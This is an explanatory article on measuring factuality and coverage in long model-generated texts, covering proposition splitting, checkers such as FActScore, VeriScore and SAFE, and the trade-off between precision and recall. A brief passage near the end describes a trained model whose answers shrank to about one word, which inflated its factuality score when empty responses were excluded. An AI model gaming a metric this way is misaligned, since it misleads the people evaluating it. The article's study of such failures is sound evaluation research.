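# Factuality and coverage metrics for long generated texts: checking atomic propositions, measuring missing detail, and the trade-off between the two

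## What do factuality and coverage mean for a long text?

Factuality measures what fraction of a text's statements a trusted source supports. Coverage measures what fraction of the information that should be in the text is actually there. Researchers use both to evaluate long texts written by language models, such as biographies, answers to open questions and detailed image captions, where a model can fail by stating something false or leaving out something true.

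An answer to a short question, such as what the capital of Australia is, is either right or wrong, so a tester can count the right ones. A 150-word biography is harder to grade because it can be partly right. For *FACTSCORE*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT and two other systems write biographies of 183 people. They paid annotators to break each biography into single pieces of information and check each piece against Wikipedia. A ChatGPT biography contained about 35 pieces, or 4.4 per sentence, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported pieces with unsupported ones.

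When a text mixes true and false claims, a single true-or-false verdict loses most of what the annotators found. Under a strict rule, one wrong date makes the whole text count as false, so a biography that is two-thirds right and one that is a tenth right both score zero. Some earlier studies added a middle label, "partially supported", but annotators can easily disagree about what it covers. Grading each sentence has the same problem, because many sentences also mix true and false claims.

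The solution is to check a smaller unit, the atomic proposition, which is a short statement that carries one piece of information and can be judged true or false. (Papers also call it an "atomic fact", "claim" or "subclaim".) For example, *Toward Robust Hyper-Detailed Image Captioning* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) splits "A house has a red roof and a chimney" into "A house has a red roof" and "A house has a chimney". A language model usually does the splitting, which has its own difficulties.

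### The two scores and their mean

Once a text is a list of propositions, factuality is a simple fraction:

**factuality = supported propositions ÷ all propositions in the text**

A proposition is "supported" if a particular knowledge source, such as Wikipedia or the image itself, bears it out. This is a weaker standard than truth. One of the systems that Min and colleagues tested wrote that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to various charities. His Wikipedia page doesn't mention this, so the claim counted as unsupported, though it may well be true. Their formula also gives every proposition the same weight, so a birthplace counts as much as a minor award. It averages only over the prompts that a model answers, so ChatGPT's score didn't fall when it declined to write about 14% or so of the people.

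Coverage has a different denominator:

**coverage = expected pieces of information that the text contains ÷ all expected pieces of information**

To measure coverage, somebody first has to decide what a good text would contain and write that down as a reference, which can be a list of facts, a set of questions or a full text. Coverage is undefined without a reference, whereas a checker can compute factuality for any text if it has something to check the text against. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) describes most work on long texts as measuring factuality, with only a "thinner thread" addressing coverage, and the need for a reference may be part of the reason.

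The two fractions are old acquaintances from the study of search engines, where they go by precision and recall, and many papers on generated text keep those names. The usual way to merge them is also borrowed, the harmonic mean known as F1:

**F1 = 2 × factuality × coverage ÷ (factuality + coverage)**

Suppose a photograph has 20 checkable details, and a model writes a caption that makes 20 claims about it. Fourteen of the claims are true, each matching a different detail, and six are false. Factuality is 14 out of 20 claims, or 0.70. Coverage is 14 out of 20 details, also 0.70, so F1 is 0.70 too. The scores are equal only because the caption makes as many claims as the photograph has details.

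Suppose two worse captions describe the same photograph. One makes a single claim, which is true. The other guesses at everything that might be in the picture and makes 100 claims, 20 of which are true and together cover every detail.

| Caption | Claims | True claims | Factuality | Coverage | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 20 | 14 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| One safe claim | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
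| Guesses at everything | 100 | 20 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

Each bad caption gets a perfect score on one of the two metrics, so their ordinary averages would be fairly high, at about 0.53 and 0.60. The harmonic mean is used because it stays close to the lower of the two scores.

Real models can come close to the one-claim caption. Lee and colleagues asked eight vision-language models (language models that also take images as input) to describe pictures in great detail. Idefics2-8B had the highest factuality of the eight, 85.2%, but the lowest coverage, 13.4%, so ranking by factuality alone would put the model with the lowest coverage first. GPT-4V had 78.6% factuality and 52.6% coverage. Coverage alone can also mislead. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) warns against using a coverage check to test for false claims, because a wordy caption mentions more of the expected objects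 and would look more truthful for that reason alone.

Real captions are about the size of the example. Jain, Barkur and colleagues (2026), in *A Glance Is All You Need*, counted the propositions in captions that an automatic system had already corrected, and found an average of 29.3, of which 22.3 were true and 7.0 false. Matching claims to details is a simplification, though. Their evaluation, which follows that of Lee and colleagues, measures factuality by checking the caption's propositions and coverage by using a separate set of multiple-choice questions about the image. A search engine's precision and recall count the same hits against two different totals, but for captions the hits differ too, so a true proposition that doesn't help answer any of the questions raises factuality without raising coverage.

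### Why word overlap is not enough

Older automatic scores compare wording rather than propositions. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, and ROUGE, which comes from summarisation, count the words and short word sequences that a text shares with a human-written reference. This works tolerably when there are only a few natural ways to say something. But an accurate long caption can be worded in many ways, so it may share few words with the reference. A caption can also share most of its words with the reference and still give an object the wrong colour.

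Lee and colleagues tested this by taking detailed captions by human writers and adding to each a short description of a plausible object that was not in the picture. BLEU rose from 4.2 to 4.9 and ROUGE from 22.0 to 22.3, probably because the extra text contained more words that could match. Their own proposition-based score fell from 62.8 to 52.3. Correct human captions should score far above 62.8, and Lee and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the limited image understanding of GPT-4o, the model they used for checking. When they instead reversed spatial relations, so that a feather flew below the cat rather than above it, BLEU fell by only 0.1.

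The same weakness appears with summaries. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, compared ROUGE with human judgements of whether a summary was faithful to its source article. The correlations were between 0.16 and 0.20, where 1 would be perfect agreement. One summary called the Conservative politician Zac Goldsmith "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" and wrongly described him as mayor of London, but still got a respectable score because it shared enough words with the reference.

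### Where the approach comes from

In 2004, before any of these models existed, Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau proposed the Pyramid method, which grades summaries by counting pieces of content. Annotators read several human summaries of the same material and mark the "summary content units", pieces of meaning that recur across summaries in different words. Units that more writers included get more weight, and a new summary is scored on the total weight of the units it contains. They designed the method to judge the choice of content, at a time when summarisers mostly copied sentences and invented content was less of a concern.

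By 2020 neural summarisers were writing their own sentences, and concern about their accuracy had grown. Maynez and colleagues gave annotators 500 BBC articles with one-sentence summaries from four systems, and asked them to mark every span that the article did not support. Depending on the system, 73% to 79% of the summaries had at least one such span. So did 77% of the summaries by the BBC's journalists, who add background that the article leaves out. Maynez and colleagues therefore distinguished a faithful summary, which the document supports, from a factual one, which is true of the world. For example, one system dated the London mayoral election to 2016. The date was correct, but the summary was unfaithful because the article never gave the year. However, over 90% of the material that the systems added from outside the article was wrong.

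*FEQA* (2020), which tests faithfulness by question answering, reported that factual errors became more frequent as summarisers copied less from the source. Copying is therefore the safe strategy, and Maynez and colleagues noted that a system that only repeats a document's first sentence gets full marks for faithfulness, because the document always supports that sentence. They concluded that a faithfulness score has to be combined with a score that compares the summary with a reference, but the only such score they could suggest was something like ROUGE.

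*FACTSCORE* then judged each atomic proposition instead of the whole summary, and checked it against Wikipedia instead of a single article. It does not measure coverage, as Min and colleagues acknowledge. Their example is a biography of Mary I of England that has high factual precision and tells how she lost her place in the line of succession, but not how she regained it and became queen. The gap also shows in their comparison of Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B, two open models of the same size. Both had a factuality of roughly 40%, but an Alpaca biography contained 17 propositions and a Vicuna biography 46. Min and colleagues recommended reporting the number of facts and the rate of refusals alongside the score. This helps, but a count of facts doesn't show whether the text includes the important ones.

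Lee and colleagues measure both factuality and coverage for image captions in a paper at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. They score factuality by propositions, and coverage by having a language model answer detailed questions about an image using only the caption. In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) define the two measures for written answers. Precision is the share of a response's claims that retrieved documents support, and recall is the share of the important facts in those documents that the response contains. The researchers conclude that current models do substantially better on precision than on recall. Their results support this for biographies and for a set of general writing prompts, where GPT-4o-mini reached 33.4% precision and 7.2% recall. On LongFact, a collection of prompts across 38 topics, three of the six models had higher recall than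 precision, so the gap seems to depend considerably on what people ask for and on how the reference list was drawn up.

Their table is also easy to misread. For biographies by Llama-3.1-8B, average precision is 8.0%, recall 5.0%, and F1 4.0%, which is lower than both. Presumably they computed F1 for each biography and then averaged. A biography with zero precision or zero recall gets an F1 of zero, however high its other score, and this can't be seen from the average precision and recall.

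### Other things that "coverage" can mean

Even researchers who study captions use "coverage" to mean noticeably different things. *CAPEval* (Liu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) compares each caption with a checklist of details and counts a detail as covered if the caption mentions it, rightly or wrongly. Precision is then the share of the mentioned details that the caption gets right. Suppose the earlier caption, with 14 true claims and 6 false ones, is compared with a checklist of 20 details, and the true claims match 14 of them. If the false claims misdescribe the other six, say by calling a green chair blue, coverage is 1.00 and precision is 0.70. If the false claims instead describe objects that aren't in the photograph, they match nothing on the checklist and don't affect either score, so coverage is 0.70 and precision is 1.00.

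Two further meanings of coverage come from other fields, and both appear in work on factuality. In selective prediction, a system may decline to answer when its confidence is low. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) defines coverage as the probability mass of the inputs that the system does not reject, or the share of cases it answers. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) describes the usual trade-off, in which a system that rejects more cases can make fewer errors on the rest but has lower coverage. When a program deletes doubtful propositions from a draft, this kind of coverage is the share of the draft that remains. Retention is a less confusing name for it. Retention is measured against the draft, so a draft that missed half the photograph and lost nothing in editing has a retention of 1.00.

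*CapProbe* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a caption benchmark, uses "coverage" in this selective sense. A language model reads a caption and, for each of about 74 questions on the image, either answers or replies that the caption does not settle it. Coverage is the share of questions that get a definite answer, correct or not. For GPT-4o's captions, coverage was 36.4%, and 94.5% of the definite answers were correct. Multiplying the two gives 34.4%, the share of all questions answered correctly, which is the figure to compare with Lee and colleagues' coverage.

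Conformal prediction is a statistical technique that replaces a model's single guess with a set of possible answers. Coverage is the probability that the set contains the right answer, and the technique guarantees that it is at least 1 − α, where the user picks α. For example, an α of 0.1 guarantees at least 90% coverage. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the guarantee holds on average over all inputs, so coverage can be lower for a particular kind of question. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024) applies the idea to generated text, where the "coverage guarantee" is about how often the output is correct, which is very nearly factuality. A caption reduced to its one safe claim could meet this guarantee and still leave out 19 of the 20 details.

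## How is a text split into atomic propositions?

The text must be split into a list of atomic propositions before the supported ones can be counted. This list determines the denominator of the factuality score and the exact wording the checker judges, so a bad split can change the score even if the checking is perfect.

### From a sentence to a list

Researchers usually split a text by prompting a language model with at least one worked example. Lee and colleagues do this in CapMAS, their system for correcting captions. They ask LLaMA-3-8B to break every part of the caption into numbered propositions, and their example splits "He is tall, thin, and pale" into "He is tall", "He is thin" and "He is pale". They accept output that isn't always strictly atomic.

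Suppose the caption is "A small brown dog lies on a striped rug beside an empty bowl". A good split has six propositions:

1. A dog lies on a rug.
2. The dog is small.
3. The dog is brown.
4. The rug is striped.
5. A bowl is beside the dog.
6. The bowl is empty.

The bowl could also be beside the rug, so the model has to choose one interpretation. The split also determines how much each mistake lowers the score. If the rug is plain, one proposition in six is false. But if the animal is a cat, a strict checker will reject all four propositions that mention a dog, even though the caption contains only one mistake.

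For biographies, Min and colleagues' *FACTSCORE* prompt splits one sentence at a time. It contains a one-line instruction to break the sentence into "independent facts" and several worked examples, one of which the program picks for its similarity to the new sentence. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) uses a deliberately false sentence to show what can go wrong: "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic." The table shows how four ways of splitting this sentence score when checked against an encyclopaedia that describes Babbage as an English mathematician, philosopher and engineer.

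| Split | Propositions about Babbage | Supported | Factuality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good | mathematician; philosopher; food critic; French | 2 of 4 | 0.50 |
| Incomplete | mathematician | 1 of 1 | 1.00 |
| Too coarse | French mathematician; philosopher and food critic | 0 of 2 | 0.00 |
| With inventions | the good four, plus engineer; dancer | 3 of 6 | 0.50 |

The same sentence can score anywhere from 0 to 1, depending on how it is split. The split with invented propositions gets the same score as the good split only because one invention happens to be true and the other false.

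### Requirements that conflict

A split should be atomic (one piece of information per proposition), complete (the propositions cover everything in the text) and free of invention (every proposition follows from the text). *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) adds that each proposition should make sense on its own and include only the extra information needed for that. It is hard to meet all five requirements. A checker that sees only "She won a medal in 1986" can't tell who she is. Adding a description of her would fix this, but would also add details that could be wrong.

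Researchers also don't agree on how small an atomic proposition should be. Gunjal and Durrett note that a statement about a medallist at the 1986 European Athletics Championships could stay whole or become three propositions, on the medal, the venue and the date. Wanner and colleagues use the philosopher Bertrand Russell's definition, in which an atomic fact is a property of one individual or a relation between individuals. They count events as individuals too, so "He died in California in 1980" contains four propositions: there was a death, it was his, it happened in California, and it happened in 1980. None of the methods they tested split text this finely. Given a GPT-4 sentence about Alfred Hitchcock's death, no method separated the city from the state or produced the plain statement that he had died.

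Other sentences resist splitting because their meaning depends on how the parts combine, as in these made-up examples:

| Sentence | Tempting split | Problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| He never studied law and medicine at the same time. | He never studied law. | He may have studied law first and medicine later. |
| She was the first woman to fly solo across the Atlantic. | She was the first to fly across the Atlantic. | Men had done it before her. |
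| If the dam fails, the town will flood. | The town will flood. | The condition is gone. |
| The bridge closed because the river flooded. | The bridge closed. The river flooded. | Nobody checks the "because". |
| The man may be a chef. | The man is a chef. | The caption was less certain than that. |

Keeping such sentences whole avoids these errors, but then one wrong detail makes a long proposition false. Hedged claims are hard to check even when the split preserves the hedge. A photograph of a man in a white jacket supports "may be a chef" whether or not he is one. In *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), people checked claims against search results, and one of their disagreements was over a claim that used "can" and evidence that used "could".

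### How much the splitter changes the score

Wanner and colleagues took biographies of 500 people written by each of 12 language models, split the same texts in several ways, and ran the same checker on all the results. They used the *FACTSCORE* prompt, a prompt from WiCE (a dataset for checking claims in Wikipedia), and a prompt that also included a grammatical analysis of the sentence. They also tried PredPatt, a program that uses rules to extract statements from such an analysis, and had a language model clean up its output. They wrote their own prompt too, with examples they had split by hand following Russell's principles.

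| Splitter | Propositions per biography | Share that the sentence supports | DecompScore | Factuality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Russell-style examples | 43.5 | 96.0% | 42.3 | 33.0% |
| *FACTSCORE* prompt | 32.6 | 97.2% | 31.7 | 35.3% |
| Prompt with grammar | 28.1 | 93.9% | 27.1 | 33.8% |
| WiCE prompt | 20.2 | 98.1% | 20.0 | 33.0% |
| PredPatt | 33.2 | 86.0% | 29.2 | 24.1% |

The finest split has more than twice as many propositions as the coarsest, but both give an average factuality of 33.0%. PredPatt is the clear outlier, and about one in seven of its propositions did not follow from the sentence. It turned a mention of civil rights into "Rights are civil", which Wikipedia is unlikely to state, and a sentence about John Nash's two degrees into "The bachelor possessed a master's degree".

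Model rankings are fairly consistent across splitting methods. GPT-4 came first and ChatGPT second with every method except PredPatt, which put GPT-4 third. Absolute scores are less consistent. GPT-4's factuality for the same biographies ranged from 51.1% to 56.1%, depending on the splitting prompt. These models are long out of date, but the problem also applies to newer ones, because any score of this kind depends on the splitter.

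The DecompScore column is meant to show which splitter is best. A model checks whether each proposition is supported by the sentence it came from, rather than by Wikipedia, and DecompScore is the average number of supported propositions per text. An incomplete or coarse split scores low because it has few propositions, and invented propositions don't count. Nobody knows the right number of propositions for a given text, so the score can only rank methods.

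The same check can filter a list of propositions. When Wanner and colleagues deleted the propositions that the original sentence didn't support, average factuality with the *FACTSCORE* prompt rose from 35.3% to 38.0%. ChatGPT's factuality rose from 52.2% to 59.9%, while Alpaca 7B's barely changed. The data included refusals, such as apologies for having no information about a person, and removing the spurious "facts" extracted from them probably explains much of ChatGPT's gain.

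The worked examples in a prompt seem to matter more than the instruction. Two prompts with different instructions but the same examples split the Nash sentence identically. Both splits also have a flaw that comes from the examples, repeating a proposition with one more detail each time. "Nash earned a degree" might be followed by "Nash earned a degree in mathematics" and "Nash earned a degree in mathematics in 1948". If he had no degree, that single error would count three times.

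### Training a model to split

Huang (2025), in *DecMetrics*, objects that a splitter could get a very high DecompScore by paraphrasing the same claim over and over, and that the score doesn't test completeness directly. Huang proposes three measures instead, all of which use a model that judges whether one statement supports another:

- **Completeness** is the estimated probability that the propositions, taken together, cover the original claim.
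- **Correctness** is the share of propositions that the original claim supports.
- **Semantic entropy** measures variety. A program puts propositions in the same cluster if one supports the other, and then computes −Σ P(C) log P(C), where P(C) is the share of propositions in cluster C.

Four unrelated propositions have an entropy of log 4, or about 1.39, while four paraphrases of one proposition have an entropy of 0. Entropy is not useful on its own, because a model can raise it by listing unrelated statements. In Huang's comparison, Llama-3.2-3B had by far the highest entropy, 2.62, but a correctness of only 10.8%.

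Huang then trained small models to split claims, first on examples and then by reinforcement learning with the sum of the three measures as the reward. The largest, with 0.78 billion parameters, reached 93.7% completeness and 99.0% correctness, compared with 95.7% and 94.8% for Qwen3-32B, a model about 40 times its size. Most of this performance came from training on examples, as the figures were already 93.7% and 98.9% before reinforcement learning. The test was also easy, because its claims contain about 1.5 propositions each, far fewer than a typical sentence of a ChatGPT biography.

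Splitting text better by these measures didn't improve fact-checking. Huang ran seven checkers on a benchmark of claims, and all seven were less accurate with the trained model's propositions than with the whole claims, by between 0.1 and 6.6 percentage points. Huang attributes this to the rule for combining verdicts, under which a claim passes only if all its propositions do, so one hard-to-verify detail is enough to make it fail. Factuality scores don't use that rule, so the result is only weak evidence that they have the same problem.

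### How much context to add

The *FACTSCORE* prompt does not replace pronouns. Song and colleagues point out that it extracts "His notable film credits include The Game" from a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty. Later pipelines therefore add decontextualisation. SAFE, which Jerry Wei and colleagues published in 2024, extracts propositions, rewrites vague references, and then discards propositions that seem irrelevant to the question.

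Replacing a pronoun with a name does not always identify the person. In an example from Gunjal and Durrett, a text about the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson credits her with the athletics medal mentioned above. "Ann Jansson won a medal" can look true if a source about someone else with that name supports it. But if the proposition describes her as "the Swedish footballer born on 6 May 1957 who played for Hammarby IF", it needs a source that confirms her birthday and club as well as the medal, and such sources are rare.

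Their compromise is the "molecular fact", which adds just enough context to a proposition to make its meaning unambiguous. Formally, it is the unambiguous rewording that the largest number of documents would fully support. To identify a man named Jason Martin, "rugby player" is better than "former player for North Queensland Cowboys", because more documents about him will mention it.

Two prompts to GPT-4 Turbo produce molecular facts. In the first, the model identifies the proposition's main subject and checks, from its own knowledge, whether others share the name. If so, it names a type of detail that would tell them apart, such as profession or year of birth. In the second, it finds that detail in the text and adds it to the proposition. The method assumes that only one name per proposition is ambiguous, and it can't resolve the ambiguity if the namesake is missing from the model's knowledge.

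To measure the harm from too much context, Gunjal and Durrett used ChatGPT answers from a dataset with 812 claims. They rewrote the propositions with a simple prompt and with SAFE's stricter one, and looked for rewrites that added a second fact. For example, the rewrite of "The album was released in 2018" also stated that the album, "Blackpink in Your Area", was a compilation. They then generated an article that supported everything in the answer except the second fact, and tested whether the verdict on the proposition changed from supported to unsupported.

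It changed for 13.4% of claims with the simple prompt and 3.9% with SAFE's. After reading these cases, they judged that 72.5% and 43.8% of them, respectively, did contain too much context, or about 10% and 2% of all claims. At the average rate of roughly 6%, an answer with 15 propositions would have at least one such error about 60% of the time, if the errors were independent.

### Leaving out what nobody can check

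Biographies consist almost entirely of checkable statements, but answers to open questions also contain opinions, advice and analogies. One answer that Song and colleagues examined compares the plant pigment betacyanin to a superhero's cape. The analogy is harmless, but no source will support it, so it counts as an error if the splitter extracts everything.

The VeriScore metric extracts only verifiable claims, meaning claims that describe a single event or state with the details needed to identify it. The prompt excludes stories, personal experiences, hypotheticals, opinions, suggestions and instructions. Quotations stay word for word, with their source if the text gives one. The model extracts claims from one marked sentence at a time. Its input also includes the original question, up to three sentences before the marked one and up to one after it, so the model can replace pronouns with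 what they refer to without a separate step.

VeriScore's claims are often larger than atomic propositions. "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California, U.S." counts as one claim because it describes one event. If the year were wrong, the whole claim would be unsupported, whereas with a finer split only one of several propositions would be. Song and colleagues accept larger claims because some statements lose their meaning when divided, such as the statement that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct rather than political disagreement.

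Three annotators compared VeriScore's and SAFE's lists of claims for 120 texts. Of the 360 judgements, only 26 favoured SAFE. However, the test gave VeriScore an advantage. The annotators had to prefer the list with the most verifiable and the least unverifiable content, which is what VeriScore was designed to produce, and the researchers left out SAFE's relevance filter to save time and money. In a separate small test, that filter removed 11% of 211 claims, and more than half of the removed claims were relevant.

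More convincing evidence comes from running the extractor on different kinds of text written by GPT-4. It found 2.08 verifiable claims per sentence in biographies and 0.03 in short stories, roughly as expected. The score leaves out opinions and hypotheticals, which suits short stories but also means that a false statement goes unchecked if a model phrases it as an opinion.

VeriScore is still in use. *VeriFastScore* (2025) keeps its definition of a verifiable claim and speeds up the pipeline, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore with GPT-5.

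### When true propositions make a false text

A checker that judges each proposition separately can't detect when two of them don't belong together. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) found a biography by a Llama 2 model in which Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. A swimmer called Dick Hanley was born in 1936, and a different Dick Hanley, known for American football, died in 1970. Wikipedia supports every proposition, so the biography's factuality is 100% even though it combines two people into one.

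Their repair, D-FActScore, changes what each proposition is checked against:

1. Split the text as usual.
2. Group the propositions that a reader with no other knowledge would take to be about the same person.
3. Find the Wikipedia page that best matches each group.
4. Check every proposition in the group against that page only.

The score is still the number of supported propositions divided by the total. All the propositions in the Hanley biography form one group, so whichever page the evaluator picks, the facts about the other man count as unsupported. If a text makes clear that it describes two people with the same name, its propositions form two groups, and the score doesn't drop for covering both.

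To test it, Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that several people on Wikipedia share. They gave each model five retrieved passages per name, often about different people, and asked for a biography. Human annotators then scored 100 biographies from each of three models.

| Model | Ordinary factuality | D-FActScore | People a reader would see | People actually described |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
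| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |

ChatGPT usually distinguished between people with the same name. Llama scored higher than Tulu on ordinary factuality but lower on D-FActScore, because it copied sentences from the passages well but was poor at identifying whom they described. The gaps would be much smaller for ordinary names, since the researchers chose these names to be difficult. An automatic version with GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT ranked the three models in the same order by D-FActScore, but its scores were too high, with Llama at 86.4% instead of 78.4%.

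Molecular facts address the same problem by changing how claims are worded, since "Dick Hanley, the swimmer, died in 1970" is false on its own. Neither method catches a false link between two true statements. Chiang and Lee give the example "Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain." Both statements pass, but the causal claim connecting them is not checked.

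In *VERIFACT*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) try to recover such links. They first studied 451 propositions that SAFE had extracted from answers by two models, and found that 12.7% were incomplete. Of these, 51% had lost a condition and 38% had ambiguous names or terms. For example, one answer stated that the price of gold could drop by 20–50% or more if demand for gold jewellery disappeared, but SAFE left out the condition. SAFE extracted about 24.5 propositions per answer and missed an average of 1.24 relations of time, cause or condition.

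VeriFact starts from the list of propositions SAFE produces. A program finds stretches of the answer that match no proposition. Three language models then judge whether any of these stretches expresses a missing relation and whether any existing proposition is incomplete. If any of the three finds a problem, a model rewrites the proposition or adds a new one. Single models agreed poorly with human annotators, but together the three caught 89% of the incomplete propositions and 85% of the missing relations. They also raise false alarms, which Liu and colleagues consider fairly harmless because a needless rewrite can still be correct.

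VeriFact cut the share of incomplete propositions from SAFE's 56.7% to 22.5% on answers chosen for having many such faults. This comparison favours VeriFact because GPT-4o did the grading with the same prompt that VeriFact uses to find faults, and GPT-4o is also one of VeriFact's three judges. A version without GPT-4o still reduced the share to 26.3%. VeriFact also recovered 87.1% of the propositions that human annotators had written for the same answers, compared with 77.5% for SAFE.

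Incomplete propositions tend to make a text look more accurate than it is. When annotators completed them by hand, the verdict changed for 24.9%, with far fewer supported and many more contradicted. If about 13% of all propositions are incomplete and a quarter of those get a different verdict once completed, roughly 3% of all verdicts would change. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different samples.

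### Whether two runs give the same list

A language model may split the same text differently on a second run, even with the same prompt. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, scored the same responses twice with VeriScore and got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. Most of the models they compared produced 25 to 30 claims per response, and a single different claim makes two lists differ, so the scores may vary much less than the lists do. But a difference of a point or two between models could easily be noise, and comparing the models on the same prompts, as they do, doesn't remove that noise.

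Two of the researchers also read 300 extracted claims, and both judged that 24 of them (8%) were not claims. The sample contained equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims, so the rate among all extracted claims may differ.

Extracting only verifiable claims also makes it unclear how to score a response that has none. Amatya and colleagues trained one model whose answers to general instructions shrank to about one word. Its factuality was 10.1% when responses without claims counted as zero, and 78.1% when they were left out.

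## How is a proposition checked against written sources?

A checker searches a knowledge source for evidence about a proposition and decides whether that evidence supports it. Usually a search tool finds the evidence and a language model makes the decision. A true proposition can fail the check because the source never mentions it, because the search misses the right passage, or because the model misreads the passage. The final score doesn't show which of these happened. The main pipelines differ mostly in which source they search and how thoroughly they search it.

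### One Wikipedia article

*FACTSCORE* uses a single source, the Wikipedia article on the person whose biography it checks. For a response y with a list of propositions A and a knowledge source C, Min and colleagues write the factuality fraction as:

**f(y) = (1 ÷ |A|) × Σ I(C supports a)**

Here |A| is the number of propositions, and I equals 1 if the source supports proposition a and 0 if it doesn't. The formula makes three assumptions:

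1. Whether the source supports a proposition is beyond dispute.
2. Every proposition matters equally.
3. Pieces of information in the source don't conflict or overlap.

Biographies and Wikipedia meet these assumptions fairly well, but not completely. Pairs of annotators gave the same label to 88% to 96% of propositions, depending on which system wrote the biography. Min and colleagues traced about 70% of the disagreements to propositions that were debatable. For example, the title of Gerhard Fischer's Wikipedia article calls him an inventor, but he commercialised the metal detector rather than inventing it. Wikipedia also gives two years for the start of Tim Fischer's term as Australian ambassador to the Holy See.

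The human-labelled scores date from early 2023 and are now mainly of historical interest. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which combines a language model with a search engine, 71.5%. PerplexityAI could have scored 100% by copying the right Wikipedia page. Part of its shortfall comes from the roughly 16% of its propositions that annotators marked as irrelevant, which count as failures in the score. Some of these came from search results about something else, and others elaborated on a claim that had already failed. Excluding irrelevant propositions would raise PerplexityAI's score to about 85% and ChatGPT's to about 65%.

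Min and colleagues also read 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported propositions to see what had gone wrong.

| Problem | Share | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A Wikipedia sentence contradicts the proposition | 43.3% | A "Pitcher of the Week" award became "Pitcher of the Year" |
| The page doesn't mention something it should | 23.3% | Neither the actress's page nor the film's page mentions her role |
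| The proposition is subjective | 16.7% | A journalist's praise, copied as fact |
| The annotator made a mistake | 10.0% | The fact was on a different Wikipedia page |
| The proposition is irrelevant | 3.3% | A remark that little is known about the person |
| Wikipedia is inconsistent and wrong | 3.3% | One award in a table, several in the text |

Fewer than half of these "errors" directly contradict Wikipedia. PerplexityAI's unsupported sentences had citations about as often as its supported ones (37.6% and 36.0%), so a citation did not indicate that a sentence was accurate.

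Human checking cost $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues built an automatic estimator. A retriever picks five passages from the person's Wikipedia page, each up to 256 tokens (words or parts of words) long. A language model then receives the passages, the proposition and the question "True or False?", and the program compares the probabilities of the two answers. If the model doesn't provide probabilities, the program looks for the word "True" or "False" in its reply.

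Using passages brought ChatGPT's score for its own biographies much closer to the human annotators' score of 58.3%. It gave them 90.1% when checking from memory and 65.1% with passages. A stricter version also hides each word of the proposition in turn and measures how well a model that draws on Wikipedia text can fill the gap. The proposition must pass both tests. The second test helps catch unsupported claims that sound likely. For example, it rejected the claim that Samuel Oboh, whom Wikipedia describes as a Canadian architect, is Nigerian. Several other checkers accepted that claim, apparently because of his name.

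With a small LLaMA model as the checker, the stricter version scored ChatGPT's biographies at 58.7%, 0.4 points from the human figure. But a checker can get the average right by making equal numbers of mistakes in both directions. Flipping a coin for every proposition would give 50%, which is within about 8 points of the human scores for both InstructGPT and ChatGPT. The LLaMA version was worse at finding individual unsupported propositions in ChatGPT's biographies than ChatGPT with passages (an F1 of 70.5 against 80.2). The average from ChatGPT as a checker was further off because it mostly erred by accepting unsupported propositions.

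Min and colleagues examined 30 of the mistakes that ChatGPT made when checking propositions against passages. In 70% of them, the passages contained no direct evidence. ChatGPT had the right passage but gave the wrong verdict in only 3%. At least for these models, failing to find evidence was a bigger problem than misinterpreting it.

### Searching the web

A biography often contains facts about people and things other than its subject. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty that says Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. The film's Wikipedia page confirms this, but Flaherty's page doesn't, so *FACTSCORE* counts it as an error. Vague references, such as "the film" instead of its title, cause further errors.

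SAFE, from Google DeepMind, addresses both problems. After rewriting vague references and filtering out propositions that seem irrelevant, it searches the web for each remaining one. A language model writes five Google queries by default, using the results of earlier queries to write each later one. The model then decides whether the collected results support the proposition.

Checking propositions this way takes a lot of computation. Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025) calculate in *FaStfact* that checking a text with N sentences and M propositions takes N + (3 + q)M language model calls, where q is the number of web searches per proposition. For 20 sentences, 50 propositions and five searches per proposition, that is 420 calls and 250 searches. *FACTSCORE* needs 70 calls and no web searches for the same text.

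SAFE became known for a claim of "superhuman" performance. According to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*, SAFE's verdicts matched those of human raters on 72% of roughly 16,000 facts. In a sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right in 76 cases. If that sample is typical, the raters were wrong and SAFE right on about 21% of all facts, while SAFE was wrong and the raters right on about 7%. Both error rates are probably higher, because SAFE and a rater can make the same mistake.

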